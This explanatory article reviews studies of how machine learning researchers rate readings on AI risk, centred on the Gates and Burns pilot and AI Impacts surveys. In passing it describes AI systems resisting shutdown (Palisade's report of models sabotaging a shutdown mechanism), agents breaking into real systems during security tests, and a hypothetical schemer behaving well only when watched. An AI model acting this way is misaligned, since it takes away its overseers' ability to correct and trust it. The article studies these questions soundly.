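# Paid-reading experiments on AI risk with machine learning researchers

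## What is a paid-reading experiment, and why pay researchers to read about AI risk?

A paid-reading experiment is a study that pays people to read or watch assigned material and records their reactions. A handful of researchers have used the method, or parts of it, to find out what machine learning (ML) researchers, who study systems that learn from data, think of warnings about advanced AI. The participants they sought were usually people who had published at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, the field's main conferences.

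Only one published study fits this description exactly. Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, and Collin Burns paid about 28 conference authors to work through eight readings and talks, and reported their ratings in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (2022). Studies related to this pilot each lack pay, ML researchers, or any reading longer than a few paragraphs.

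### The argument in the texts

Most of the material returns to an argument that Stuart Russell, an AI researcher and textbook author, made in a short 2014 essay. Researchers have long used the essay as test material. Gates and Burns put it on their list. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe), Field (2025) tested an excerpt on AI experts. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has shown conference authors a summary of the argument, and its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reproduces the wording.

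Russell worries about a system that makes very good decisions in pursuit of a slightly wrong goal, whether or not the system is conscious. AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Russell expects it to be hard because human values are difficult to pin down, so any objective people specify will probably leave something out.

Leaving a variable out of the objective matters so much because of how optimisation works. When n variables describe an outcome but the objective depends on only k of them, the system still searches for the setting of all n that scores highest. Nothing in the objective holds the other n − k variables near their present values, so wherever pushing one of them further raises the score even slightly, the best plan pushes it as far as it will go. For example, a scheduling program's sole objective might be parcels delivered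 per hour, which doesn't include drivers' rest. If longer shifts raise that number slightly, the top-scoring schedule has the longest shifts the program can impose. Russell writes that this will "often" happen, and "often" seems right because a neglected variable with no effect on the score can stay where it is.

Russell's argument gives a reason to doubt that people will always be able to use the ordinary remedy for a bad objective, which is to notice the damage, switch the system off and try again. A system with almost any task will do better at it if it keeps running and has more money, computing power or access. A sufficiently capable planner would therefore tend to protect its own operation and gather resources, even without being given those aims or valuing survival for its own sake. Researchers call this tendency instrumental convergence. "Power-seeking", which appears in the title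 of one of the pilot's talks, is a name for much the same behaviour.

The texts then turn to existential risk, which the AI Impacts survey describes as "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". If a system with the wrong goal is better at planning than the people trying to correct it, they may permanently lose control of it. This step in the argument needs the most extra premises. Somebody must build systems that capable and give them enough freedom to act, and developers must not have already learned the lesson from a smaller failure.

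A reader can stop agreeing at any step of the argument, and several of the nine statements Field asked experts to rate are reasons to do so. Someone who agrees that "Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives" rejects instrumental convergence. Someone who agrees that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly may accept everything about faulty objectives and still not expect a catastrophe. And someone who thinks artificial general intelligence (for Field, AI that beats the best human scientists at research) is too far away to worry about need not dispute the reasoning. So when a researcher reports agreeing with a text about AI risk, it matters how far through the argument the text went.

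### Why machine learning researchers

Machine learning researchers are an obvious audience for material on AI risk because they build the systems and have the skills to work on the problem. In *Announcing the AI Safety Field Building Hub* (2022), which sought helpers for this kind of outreach, Gates wrote that the ultimate aim was to get more very talented people into alignment research, and judged that others were neglecting people at PhD level and above. Students change direction fairly readily, but established researchers mostly won't unless they can get jobs, publications and prestige in the new area, and those depend on the field as a whole. Gates concluded that the general opinion of AI researchers also had to shift, so that safety work would no longer hurt a researcher's career. Gates also thought that clumsy outreach could do more harm among researchers than among students, which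 is a reason to test materials on a few dozen people before sending them to thousands.

Marius Hobbhahn reached a similar view after talking about AI safety with roughly 100 to 200 academics, most of them PhD students. He described these conversations in *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (2022). Academics who never work on AI safety themselves still teach the next generation, review its papers and make funding decisions, so whether they regard the field as reasonable or as science fiction affects everyone who does want to work on it.

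Many machine learning researchers had not encountered the argument for AI risk. Early in 2022 Gates interviewed 97 researchers with papers at NeurIPS or ICML, and 41% had heard of AI alignment in any capacity, according to Gates's *Retrospective on the AI Safety Field Building Hub* (2023). Gates liked using surveys to introduce researchers to the topic because they can reach more people than one interviewer can, and because Gates found the interviews tiring.

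That makes the pilot an odd mix of measurement and outreach, and Gates was open about it. The retrospective calls the project an "outreach survey" and says the overall goal was to make ML researchers more interested in alignment. Half a year earlier, the announcement had described what seems to be the same project as a way to get experts to engage with existing AI arguments and criticise them. The two aims can share a reading list for a while, but they favour different designs. Someone seeking criticism should give the strongest version of the argument to the most sceptical qualified reader available and welcome a devastating reply, whereas a recruiter will look for readings that researchers like. The pilot's title, which refers to what researchers "find compelling", leans toward recruitment.

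### Why pay them

*Idea: Pay experts to provide detailed critiques / analyses of EA ideas* proposes paying for criticism. It was posted on the forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has taken a strong interest in AI risk. The post's author was frustrated that critics of AI risk published pieces that skipped the arguments the author wanted them to address, and that a question after a talk was too short to get a definite answer. The post suggests paying experts for a few hours or days to respond point by point to a particular text. Organisations already pay experts for short contracts, travel to workshops and commissioned articles, so paying them to read carefully would not be unusual. The author conceded that many experts care about prestige at least as much as money, and that they will write a review article or sit on a panel for the prestige,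 while answering a blog post brings very little.

Time is another reason to pay researchers. The pilot survey took five hours, and few busy specialists will spend an afternoon reading long essays by strangers. The format of the literature adds to the problem. Hobbhahn found that PhD students and postdocs tended not to take blog posts seriously but did take papers seriously, even those that had not been peer reviewed. The pilot's eight items were all essays, blog posts or recorded talks, not conference papers. Without payment, many of the people Gates and Burns wanted to hear from would probably never have opened them.

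That last point is a judgement, since none of these projects sent the same long reading list to paid and unpaid researchers and compared who finished it. The closest evidence comes from the interviews. When asked how the invitations had worked, Gates expected that some of the researchers would not have talked at all without the money.

AI Impacts pays people to take its surveys. Its *FAQ* on survey methods explains that payment is meant to raise the response rate and so reduce the bias that arises when only some kinds of people answer. The same reasoning applies to paying people to read. Self-selection, the difference between people who choose to take part and people who do not, is presumably a greater problem with long essays on AI risk, because those who read them unpaid are likely to be the ones who already find the subject interesting.

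### Liking, agreeing and changing one's mind

An experimenter who pays researchers to read a text still has to decide what to ask them, such as whether they liked it, whether they agreed with it, or whether it changed their minds. These answers can differ, because a reader can enjoy an essay and reject its thesis, or find it tedious and be unable to fault it.

Agreement and change are the two outcomes people most often confuse. Suppose a study measures stated concern, meaning how worried people say they are about AI, on a Likert scale (a numbered answer scale) from 1 to 7. One researcher answers 6 both before and after reading, while another moves from 2 to 4. Judged by agreement, the text did well with the first researcher and badly with the second, but it changed only the second researcher's answer. An experimenter who asks only after the reading cannot tell whether the text persuaded people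 or they were already persuaded.

Gates and Burns asked researchers to rate how much they liked and agreed with each text and how informative they found it, but published no measure of the researchers' views before and after reading. Their data can therefore rank the texts by reception but cannot show which ones changed anyone's views. One commenter on the write-up suggested asking how far each piece had shifted the researchers' views on existential risk.

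Asking the same question twice goes only part of the way. People may answer differently the second time because they have now thought about the question, or because they have guessed what the experimenter hopes to hear, which psychologists call a demand effect. The standard repair is to give some readers a control passage, a text without the argument under test, and to let chance decide who reads what. Random assignment, as this is known, leaves the groups differing only by chance before they read. The estimated effect of the text is then

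(average change among its readers) − (average change among readers of the control passage).

If concern rises by 0.4 points in the group that reads the text and by 0.3 in the control group, the estimated effect of the text is 0.1 points. Subtracting the control group's change removes the effect of being asked the same question twice, since that happens in both groups. It removes demand effects only in part, because someone who has just read an essay on human extinction can guess the hoped-for answer more easily than someone who has read an ordinary news story about AI.

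Even a clean measurement of change would measure only what people say. In Hobbhahn's conversations, academics who agreed that the problem was serious and knew they could contribute rarely did anything differently afterwards.

### The pilot and its relatives

Two more studies belong in the comparison. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the 2023 AI Impacts survey, in which some of the 2,778 respondents read a summary of Russell's argument and then answered three questions about it. The most recent related study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), surveyed the audience at a public event at Harvard in March 2026, asking the same questions before and after a talk and a moderated conversation. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the talk.

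| Study | Were the readers ML researchers? | Were they paid? | Was there an assigned text? | Was it randomly assigned? | Were views measured before and after? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gates and Burns, 2022 pilot | Yes | Yes | Yes, eight readings and talks | No, everyone had the same list in the same order | No such measure published |
| Field, reading experiment | Mostly, with some AI safety researchers | No payment mentioned | Yes, one short passage each | Yes, one of four | Yes |
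| Grace and colleagues, 2023 survey | Yes | Yes, $50 or a donation to charity | A brief summary inside a longer survey | No, though chance decided who got which questions | No |
| Gates, 2022 interviews | Yes | Yes | No, the interviewer presented the argument | No | No, only a follow-up e-mail months later |
| Kestin and Soares, 2026 event | No, a public audience | No payment mentioned | No, a live talk and discussion | No | Yes |

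No study in the table has a yes in every column. The pilot paid the right readers and gave them by far the most reading, but it had no comparison group. Field had a comparison group and repeated its questions, but asked for very little reading, which the consent form described as an excerpt of under five minutes. The form also calls participation "entirely voluntary" and mentions no payment, so the study should not be counted as paid reading. Participants in the pilot spent an afternoon reading Russell and seven other authors, while respondents to the AI Impacts survey read a few sentences of Russell's argument partway through a questionnaire that took about 15 minutes.

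People outside machine learning have also been paid to read about AI risk. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, recommended a $231,000 contract for superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, to review Joe Carlsmith's report on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk. They supplied forecasts along with their reviews, as Carlsmith explains in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. The pilot's list for ML researchers also included Carlsmith's argument, as a recorded talk.

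## Which readings did researchers rate highest, and how firm is the ranking?

Of the eight readings, researchers rated "More is Different for AI", a series of blog posts by Berkeley machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt, highest and Carlsmith's talk lowest. One commenter on the write-up planned to send researchers the top two, which seems a reasonable use of the result. Why those two ranked highest, and whether researchers really preferred the third text to the fifth, is much harder to tell, because only about 28 people rated the readings and they all read them in the same order with the authors' names attached.

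### How the pilot worked

In *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, Gates and Burns selected authors at random from the 2021 editions of NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. The readings took up about three and a half hours of a larger five-hour survey. Most items got 28 ratings, and a few got 29 or 30, all from the same group of people. Because anyone selected could decline, the readers are not a random sample of conference authors.

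Gates and Burns chose the texts from a long list, mostly by intuition about what researchers would like. They preferred short items and ones aimed at an ML audience, which they expected researchers to like more. They also shortened the longer items, so participants watched the first 37 minutes of Carlsmith's talk and the first 48 of one by Gates, and read only the introduction and first three posts of Steinhardt's series. Participants could read a talk's transcript instead if one existed. A ninth item, three pages of projections about AI timelines and risk, was on the list but nobody rated it.

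### The eight readings

Participants started with a half-hour overview made up of two essays. One was Russell's "Of Myths and Moonshine" (2014), on systems that pursue a slightly wrong goal very well. In the other, "Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns" (2022), Sam Bowman of New York University argues that language models may improve fast enough for people who work on them to take long-term dangers seriously. (NLP is natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language.)

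Steinhardt's posts (2022) came next. Steinhardt argues that AI systems gain new abilities and fail in new ways as they grow, so experience with today's systems is an incomplete guide to future ones. The posts contrast an engineering approach to AI risk, which reasons from existing systems, with a philosophy approach, which reasons from thought experiments about far more capable ones. Steinhardt thinks ML researchers underrate the philosophy approach.

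Researchers then spent half an hour on each of three works, by Carlsmith, Cotra and Christiano. "Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI" (2021), by Carlsmith, a philosopher, argues step by step that people will probably be able to build AI systems that plan and act in the world, will have reasons to do so, and may find it hard to stop those systems from seeking power. People could then permanently lose control. "Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning" (2021), by Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, compares training an AI system to an eight-year-old hiring an adult to run a company the child has inherited. The child can judge candidates only by how they perform in a trial, and a schemer who wants the company can perform as well as an honest manager. "Current work in AI Alignment" (2019), a talk by Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI systems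 from human feedback, divides the problem into parts and explains which research addresses each one.

The last two items were lighter. Gates's "Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI" (2022) describes what researchers said in the 2022 interviews, and Gates and Burns allowed 45 minutes for it. "Frequent arguments about alignment" (2021), by OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, is written as a debate between a sceptic and an advocate over whether alignment needs its own research. Schulman's piece took 15 minutes.

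### The ratings

After each item, participants rated how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative they found it, on a Likert scale from 1 to 7 with 4 as neutral. The liking scale ran from "I hated it" to "I loved it". Gates and Burns reported the results as rough rankings, with some items tied.

| Reading | Overall place | Liked | Agreed | Informative | Place in reading order |
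|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt, blog posts | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Gates, talk | 2 | 2 | 2–5 | 2 | 7 |
| Bowman, essay | 3 | 3–5 | 2–5 | 3 | 2 |
| Schulman, blog post | 4 | 3–5 | 2–5 | 4–7 | 8 |
| Russell, essay | 5 | 3–5 | 2–5 | 4–7 | 1 |
| Christiano, talk | 6 | 6–7 | not given | 4–7 | 6 |
| Cotra, essay | 7 | 6–7 | 6–7 | 4–7 | 5 |
| Carlsmith, talk | 8 | 8 | 6–7 | 8 | 4 |

Steinhardt ranked first on every question, and Carlsmith ranked last or tied for last on each. The reported ranking for agreement has only seven items because it leaves out Christiano's talk. Gates and Burns don't explain the omission, but the talk is a survey of research directions, so asking whether readers agree with it would be odd.

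The answers to the three questions are less independent than they look in the table. The same 28 or so people answered all three, and someone who is bored by a talk will probably rate it lower for both liking and informativeness. So Steinhardt's first place on all three questions is stronger evidence than first place on one, but much weaker evidence than three separate studies with the same winner.

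The ranking also doesn't show how far apart the readings were. Steinhardt's posts averaged 5.7 for liking and Gates's talk 5.4, so readers clearly liked both. Each average has a standard error of about 0.2, which is roughly how much it would typically change if Gates and Burns repeated the study with new readers. Multiplying by the square root of 29, the number of raters, gives a standard deviation of roughly 1.1 points among individual ratings of each text. The 0.3-point gap between first and second place is therefore about a quarter of that standard deviation.

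Effective altruists tend to admire the three lowest-rated items, and Gates and Burns think they are great. This contrast is probably the pilot's most useful finding for people who do outreach, because it suggests they shouldn't send researchers a reading just because they found it convincing themselves. However, no group of effective altruists rated the same list, so the evidence for their preferences is anecdotal.

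### Testing first place against second

A commenter on the write-up checked whether the gap at the top might be a fluke. The usual way is to divide the difference between the two averages by the standard error of that difference. If two separate groups had rated the texts, the calculation would be

t = (5.7 − 5.4) / √(0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.3 / 0.28 = 1.06.

With 29 ratings of each text, a t of 1.06 corresponds to a p-value of 0.29. If researchers in general liked the two texts equally, a study of this size would produce a gap at least this large about 29% of the time. Gates replied that they wouldn't have expected a significant difference from those numbers. Because the inputs are rounded to one decimal place, the true t could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 1.9.

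The calculation has a flaw, which is that it treats the two sets of ratings as if they came from different people. Suppose one generous reader gives Steinhardt 7 and Gates 6, while a severe one gives them 4 and 3. The ratings for each text are widely spread, but the readers agree exactly that Steinhardt's is one point better. A paired test uses this. It takes each reader's rating of one text minus the same reader's rating of the other, and asks whether the average of those differences is far from zero, so that generosity and severity cancel out. The standard error becomes

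√(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × r × SE₁ × SE₂),

where SE₁ and SE₂ are the two standard errors and r is the correlation between the two sets of ratings. If r is zero, pairing changes nothing. If r is 0.5, the standard error falls to 0.20, t rises to 1.5 and the p-value is about 0.14. If r is 0.8, t is about 2.4 and the p-value is about 0.025, which most journals would call significant. A negative r is possible too, if the people who loved Steinhardt's posts were the ones bored by a talk about interviews, and then the gap would be even less secure than the commenter's figure implies.

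The published averages aren't enough to tell whether readers really rated Steinhardt higher than Gates, but the individual ratings, which Gates and Burns posted without names, could be. Gates had considered an analysis of variance, which compares all the texts at once, but couldn't work out how to handle three answers from each reader about each text, and presented simple summaries instead. The commenter suggested averaging each reader's three answers into one score per text, which seems sensible. A Friedman test could then rank the eight scores within each reader and check whether the texts' average ranks differ by more than expected by chance. This would be a good first step before comparing any particular pair.

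Comparing every pair of the eight texts takes 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 tests. If researchers liked all eight equally, testing at the usual threshold of 0.05 would produce about 1.4 "significant" differences on average by chance alone. The Bonferroni correction, a strict remedy, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05 / 28, or about 0.002. For Steinhardt's lead over Gates to pass that threshold, the correlation between the two sets of ratings would have to be around 0.9, which is hard to believe for two such different texts.

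The ranking is even less certain in the middle of the table. If a typical paired difference has a standard error of 0.2, a study with 28 readers has an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of about 0.6 points at the usual significance threshold, or nearly 0.9 points at the strict one. Schulman finishing one place above Russell is therefore little evidence of a real difference between them.

Someone who only wants to choose an essay to email to a colleague can mostly ignore the significance tests. If two texts are equally easy to send, the one with the higher average rating is the better choice, even when the difference is far from statistically significant. The tests matter more for explaining why the texts rank in that order.

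### Eight texts are a small sample too

Gates and Burns explain the ratings by saying that researchers preferred materials aimed at an ML audience, which tended to be written by ML researchers and to be more technical and less philosophical. This is a claim about kinds of text, so the strength of the evidence depends mostly on the number of texts, which was eight, and more readers would not have made it much firmer. A study with a thousand readers could establish that researchers prefer Steinhardt to Carlsmith and still leave open whether the reason is the author's profession, the topic or the prose.

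The ranking is only loosely related to whether the author is an ML researcher. Gates, who is not an AI researcher, came second, while Christiano, who has published at these conferences, came sixth. If the three authors who are not ML researchers are Gates, Cotra and Carlsmith, they placed second, seventh and eighth, for a total of 17. Of the 56 possible sets of three places, 11 total 17 or more, so these three would do at least this badly about one time in five if the ranking had nothing to do with who wrote the texts.

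The intended audience better explains the order, since Gates's talk was about ML researchers and Christiano gave his to effective altruists. But audience, subject and tone vary together in this list. The two texts that argue most directly for existential risk, by Cotra and Carlsmith, are also among the most philosophical and were written by people outside machine learning. Separating these explanations would require matched texts, such as the same argument written once with equations and experiments and once with thought experiments.

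Gates and Burns also recommend writing short technical primers, collections of problems that researchers could start on immediately, and published papers to share. Readers' written comments give this advice some support, but the ratings don't test it, because none of the eight readings was a conference paper or a list of problems. Gates was especially interested in trying "The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective", a paper for an ML audience, but the pilot concentrated on shorter essays.

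### The fixed order and the names

Participants read the three lowest-rated texts one after another, straight after the winner, Steinhardt. They read Carlsmith (ranked eighth), then Cotra (seventh), then Christiano (sixth). Ratings recovered with Gates's talk. An effect of reading order would look much like this, but it could also be a coincidence, since three texts picked at random would occupy neighbouring slots about one time in nine. Participants may also simply have liked these three texts less.

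Reading Steinhardt's posts first may have lowered Carlsmith's ratings by contrast, since a text may seem worse after a favourite than it would alone. This effect may fade with later readings. The posts may also have given readers a way to judge what followed, because they describe two approaches to AI risk and call one of them "philosophy". A reader who had just learned the distinction would easily have placed Carlsmith on the philosophy side, and a dislike of philosophical approaches was among the recurring written complaints. But Steinhardt also advises ML researchers to take thought experiments more seriously, so reading the posts first might have made people kinder to Carlsmith. The pilot does not show which of these happened, if either did.

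Informativeness ratings are especially sensitive to reading order, because an argument is new to a reader only once. Participants had already encountered Russell's version of the claim that capable systems will tend to gather resources when they reached Carlsmith. That may have lowered Carlsmith's informativeness rating, but it can't fully explain it, since Cotra covered related ground afterwards and was rated higher on the same question. Tiredness seems a poor explanation for the overall ranking, since participants liked Gates's talk even though it was the longest item and came next to last.

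A commenter who asked about the order expected newcomers to respond very differently depending on whether they read Carlsmith first or last. The standard remedy is to vary the order between readers. Eight texts need only eight orders, arranged so that each text appears once in every position and directly follows each of the others exactly once. Three or four of the pilot's readers would have followed each order. Any contrast with Steinhardt would then have affected all the other texts equally. Varying the order would have hurt the outreach, though, because Gates and Burns's sequence runs from an overview to detailed arguments to research directions, and a newcomer who started with research directions would probably be lost.

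Participants also saw who had written each text. Another commenter suspected that this explained much of the result, arguing that readers call an idea deep when someone they respect puts it forward and "speculative" when a stranger does. The commenter proposed repeating the study with the names swapped, so that Cotra's essay was credited to famous ML researchers. Gates agreed that status and perceived expertise mattered, citing the pilot, Hobbhahn's conversations and many anecdotes, but doubted that they would have the money, energy and access to researchers to test it. Removing the names would be easier and would deceive no one, though some readers would recognise the texts.

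Gates's own talk came second, but politeness may have inflated its ratings because Gates was running the study. Gates's name appeared throughout the survey, participants were exchanging e-mails with Gates, and Gates had not yet paid them. Gates thought that being the author had changed little, because participants were generally happy to write critical comments and their comments on this talk were much like those on the others. That is somewhat reassuring, but a participant could write frank comments and still round a 5 up to a 6. If the gap between second place and the middle group is as small as the gap at the top, subtracting half a point for politeness would be enough to move the talk into the middle group. Gates and Burns give no averages for that group in their summary.

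The talk may also have earned its rating by reporting what other ML researchers think about AI risk, including their objections. These researchers heard their own doubts taken seriously by someone who had listened to about 100 of their colleagues.

### Liking a text that barely argues for the conclusion

Several commenters pointed out that Steinhardt's posts say little about AI risk, which is the most serious objection to the ranking. It would apply even if Gates and Burns had shuffled the order and hidden the names. One commenter noted that the posts make no explicit claim about existential risk and scarcely mention alignment. Another observed that the danger comes up mainly in part of the last post, and that an article on another subject could have won by the pilot's measures.

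This follows from the three questions, none of which asks whether the reader became more worried. The agreement question is also biased, because the readings demand different amounts of agreement. Agreeing with Steinhardt meant accepting that larger systems will behave in new ways, which many of the readers had seen in their own work, while agreeing with Carlsmith meant accepting a chain of premises that ends in catastrophe. If a chain has six steps and a reader gives each an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the conclusion has a probability of 0.8⁶, or about 26%. That reader would accept every step and still reject the conclusion. A text that argues for only the first step or two will therefore nearly always get more agreement.

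A low rating for Carlsmith may mean that the talk put people off, or that they understood its claims but didn't believe them. Someone choosing outreach materials would have reason to rewrite the talk in the first case, and in the second to find out which premise people doubt and perhaps ask whether they are right.

One commenter guessed that a typical researcher would read Steinhardt's posts and carry on as before, whereas someone who watched Gates's talk would at least learn that alignment is a real field with arguments behind it. Gates accepted the general point and said the write-up should have stressed that the texts differ in content as well as presentation. But Gates didn't accept the guess about readers, since nobody had data on what researchers think after different kinds of reading and other guesses were possible. Gates also thought the right choice of text depends on whether researchers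 need to think in terms of existential risk to do useful work on alignment, which is disputed. If they don't, a text that interests them in strange failures of large models may be enough, but if they do, the most popular text on the list may lead them to work on the wrong problems.

Some commenters defended gentle texts on the grounds that a researcher who starts to think about how large models can go wrong might become more open to the stronger argument a year later, or might arrive at it independently. Another commenter worried that choosing arguments for how well they convince people works equally well for false conclusions. The reply was that directing people's attention to a subject is more honest than pressing a conclusion on them, because it leaves them free to conclude that you are wrong. That reply is persuasive as long as the texts are candid about where their authors think the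 argument leads.

### One of the arguments before a much larger audience

For Russell's argument there is a check with far more people. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) records how 1,322 researchers answered when asked whether a summary of it points at an important problem:

| Does this argument point at an important problem? | Share |
|---|---|
| No, not a real problem | 5% |
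| No, not an important problem | 9% |
| Yes, a moderately important problem | 32% |
| Yes, a very important problem | 41% |
| Yes, among the most important problems in the field | 13% |

In total, 86% said the problem was at least moderately important, and 54% chose one of the top two answers. The sampling error on the 54% is under three percentage points either way, far smaller than in the pilot. Fewer than half of the survey's 2,778 respondents answered this question because AI Impacts keeps the survey short by showing most questions to a random subset of respondents. People who saw a question nearly always answered it.

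Three of the five answer options meant yes, so people choosing at random would have said yes 60% of the time, well below the observed 86%. It is fair to conclude that most ML researchers who answer such surveys do not find Russell's reasoning silly.

It is less clear how far they would act on it. Reporting the same survey, Grace and colleagues note that respondents thought the problem hard and important but did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. Of the respondents, 31% called it more valuable or much more valuable, 39% as valuable, and 30% less or much less valuable, while 57% thought it harder or much harder than other problems.

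People disagree about how to interpret this combination. *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, a commentary on the results, calls it crazy not to put alignment among the field's most important problems. One reply quotes the mathematician Richard Hamming's maxim that a problem is important only when you have a reasonable way to attack it, however large its consequences. Working scientists often use the word in this sense, which would explain why so few respondents chose the top answer. It would explain less well why over half still chose "very important" or higher for a problem that most thought unusually hard. Some respondents were probably thinking about consequences and others about whether they could make progress, and the question does not separate the two groups.

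The survey result fits the pilot, in which Russell's essay was in the large group just behind Steinhardt's posts on agreement. The summary of the essay that survey respondents read ends with King Midas getting what he asked for and does not mention extinction. Like Steinhardt's posts, it stops before the step that Carlsmith's talk is meant to defend, so its good reception is weak evidence of how the same researchers would rate that talk.

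AI Impacts has since run the survey again and presents the 2024 edition in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The 2023 edition was larger, and Grace and colleagues published a peer-reviewed account of it in October 2025.

### Who funded the pilot, and what followed

The pilot was a project of Gates's AI Safety Field Building Hub. The FTX Future Fund, Stanford University, the Long-Term Future Fund and two anonymous donors funded the hub, and Gates did not break the total down by project. The FTX Future Fund was the least certain source, because its money came from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in November 2022. Gates closed the hub soon afterwards.

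Gates had prepared for a much larger survey and would probably have started it if the funding had lasted and the pilot had gone better. By Gates's count, 8 of the 28 people who finished seemed interested in alignment afterwards, two of them highly, while two seemed actively aggravated. Gates called this ratio "not great" and wanted better numbers before going further. These counts are Gates's impressions, with no measure from before the reading for comparison, but they do show that Gates was looking for interest in alignment, which the published ratings leave out.

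Gates hoped to continue with a heavily revised survey and eventually run a version in China. No full-scale successor seems to have appeared. Gates's next organisation, Arkose, instead offered one-on-one calls to mid-career ML professionals and kept a public list of resources for them.

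## What did readers object to, and was it the writing or the claims?

The comments that the pilot's readers wrote alongside their ratings suggest that they both disliked the writing and rejected the claims. The researchers had specific reasons to doubt the argument for AI risk, and neither a more famous author nor a calmer tone would remove those doubts. But they were willing to hear the argument, since they gave high ratings to a talk that follows it to human extinction.

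### Complaints from the pilot's readers

In *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, Gates and Burns list the recurring criticisms. Readers wanted to hear from AI researchers. They disliked philosophical approaches, a focus on existential risk, and an emphasis on fears. They wanted the texts to be "realistic", not "speculative", and asked for empirical evidence.

The list has no counts, so each criticism could have come from four readers or from twenty. Gates and Burns also posted the full comments, which run to about 60 pages. A commenter who skimmed them thought many of the researchers already knew the basic case for AI safety and didn't accept it, for reasons they had not fully explained.

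Readers' wish to hear from AI researchers is slightly surprising, because five of the eight authors were AI researchers. Readers may have been thinking of the other three, Carlsmith, Cotra and Gates. Or they may have wanted evidence that many of their colleagues took the argument seriously, which a single eminent author can't provide.

The requests for realism and evidence are easier to judge, because Gates conceded part of the point at the time. Gates (2022), *Risks from advanced AI June 2022*, contains a transcript of the talk that the pilot's readers later ranked second. To illustrate faulty objectives, Gates used a boat-racing game in which the designers had rewarded an AI system for points. The system learned to steer the boat in circles in one corner, collecting bonus items instead of racing. Gates had no comparable example of a system that resists being switched off, and told the audience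 that AI systems of the day did nothing like this because they did not reason well enough or operate in complex enough settings.

A reader in 2022 who called that second step speculative was therefore describing the evidence correctly, and better writing would not have changed that. The evidence has grown since then. Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, reported in *Shutdown resistance in large language models* (2025) that some models had sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. AI agents have also broken into real organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests, in incidents that METR, an independent evaluator, examined in August 2026 and Anthropic in September 2026. Nobody is known to have given researchers the pilot's readings again since, so it is unclear how many would still call them speculative.

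### Scorn in Field's study

Field asked experts what they found most implausible or problematic about the short passage they had read, and printed four of the answers. One reader objected to a forecast of "OOM-level improvements in X-years" (an OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten). It reminded this reader of the "bullshit thinking" in the books of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who, according to the reader, expected human-level intelligence once a chip had as many transistors as a brain has neurons. A second reader complained that the authors "extrapolate naively from a graph". A third wrote, "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." The fourth was angry about governments restricting AI development, which is an objection to policy more than to any argument about risk.

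These comments are more vivid than the pilot's list but weaker as evidence. Field selected them, and the question asked for faults, so even a reader who admired the passage had to find one. Field also does not say which passage each comment is about. The two about extrapolation most likely concern *Situational Awareness*, an essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner that projects fast progress from past trends. The complaint about drama could be about the same essay or about an older warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy. None of the comments is reliable evidence against Russell's essay, the only text both studies used.

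The second reader backed up the complaint with an argument that can be checked. If Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, went on forever, transistors would become smaller than the Planck length. That is about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres, a scale at which physicists expect ordinary ideas of distance to break down. Fitting twice as many transistors into the same area halves the area of each, so its length halves about every four years. Starting from 10 nanometres, or 10⁻⁸ metres, the number of halvings needed is

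log₂(10⁻⁸ / (1.6 × 10⁻³⁵)) ≈ 89,

which would take about 350 years. So the trend has to stop at some point in the next three and a half centuries, but this is almost no evidence about whether it will stop in the next five years. The same reader also pointed out that progress might reach a plateau. That is the better objection, because a plateau could come soon enough to spoil a near-term forecast.

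### Why the interviewees disagreed

Gates's interviews are better evidence of researchers' reasons, because Gates could ask for them. Gates presented two claims to the 97 researchers. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second was that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off or limited, and that this is also dangerous.

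Ninety-five researchers responded to the first claim. At some point in the conversation, 55 called the argument valid and 58 called it invalid, so at least 18 did both. Some presumably changed their minds, and others may have accepted that objectives go wrong but doubted that much harm would follow. Either way, fewer than 58 firmly rejected the argument.

Several of those who disagreed expected developers to solve the problem in the ordinary course of their work. Gates found this view confusing, but it is a natural one for an engineer. Early versions of most products have faults, and companies fix them because customers won't pay for things that don't work. Others said developers would test a system before releasing it. Both objections assume that faults become visible before they do serious harm. A test catches a fault only if the system behaves the same way during the test as it will afterwards,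 and Cotra's story of the child hiring a manager describes a case where it doesn't. An interviewee who trusts testing and a reader persuaded by Cotra therefore disagree about whether AI systems will ever have both the ability and a reason to behave differently when watched.

Some interviewees expected designers to choose better objectives. Russell argues that even competent designers will probably omit something from any objective they write down. The interviewees could answer that a designer who notices the omission will add the missing part. A related objection was that alignment needn't be perfect, which makes sense if a slightly wrong objective produces slightly wrong behaviour. Russell argues that it may not, because a strong optimiser can push a neglected variable to an extreme. How much this matters depends on how hard the system optimises, and the boat in Gates's example is only weak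 evidence about far more capable systems.

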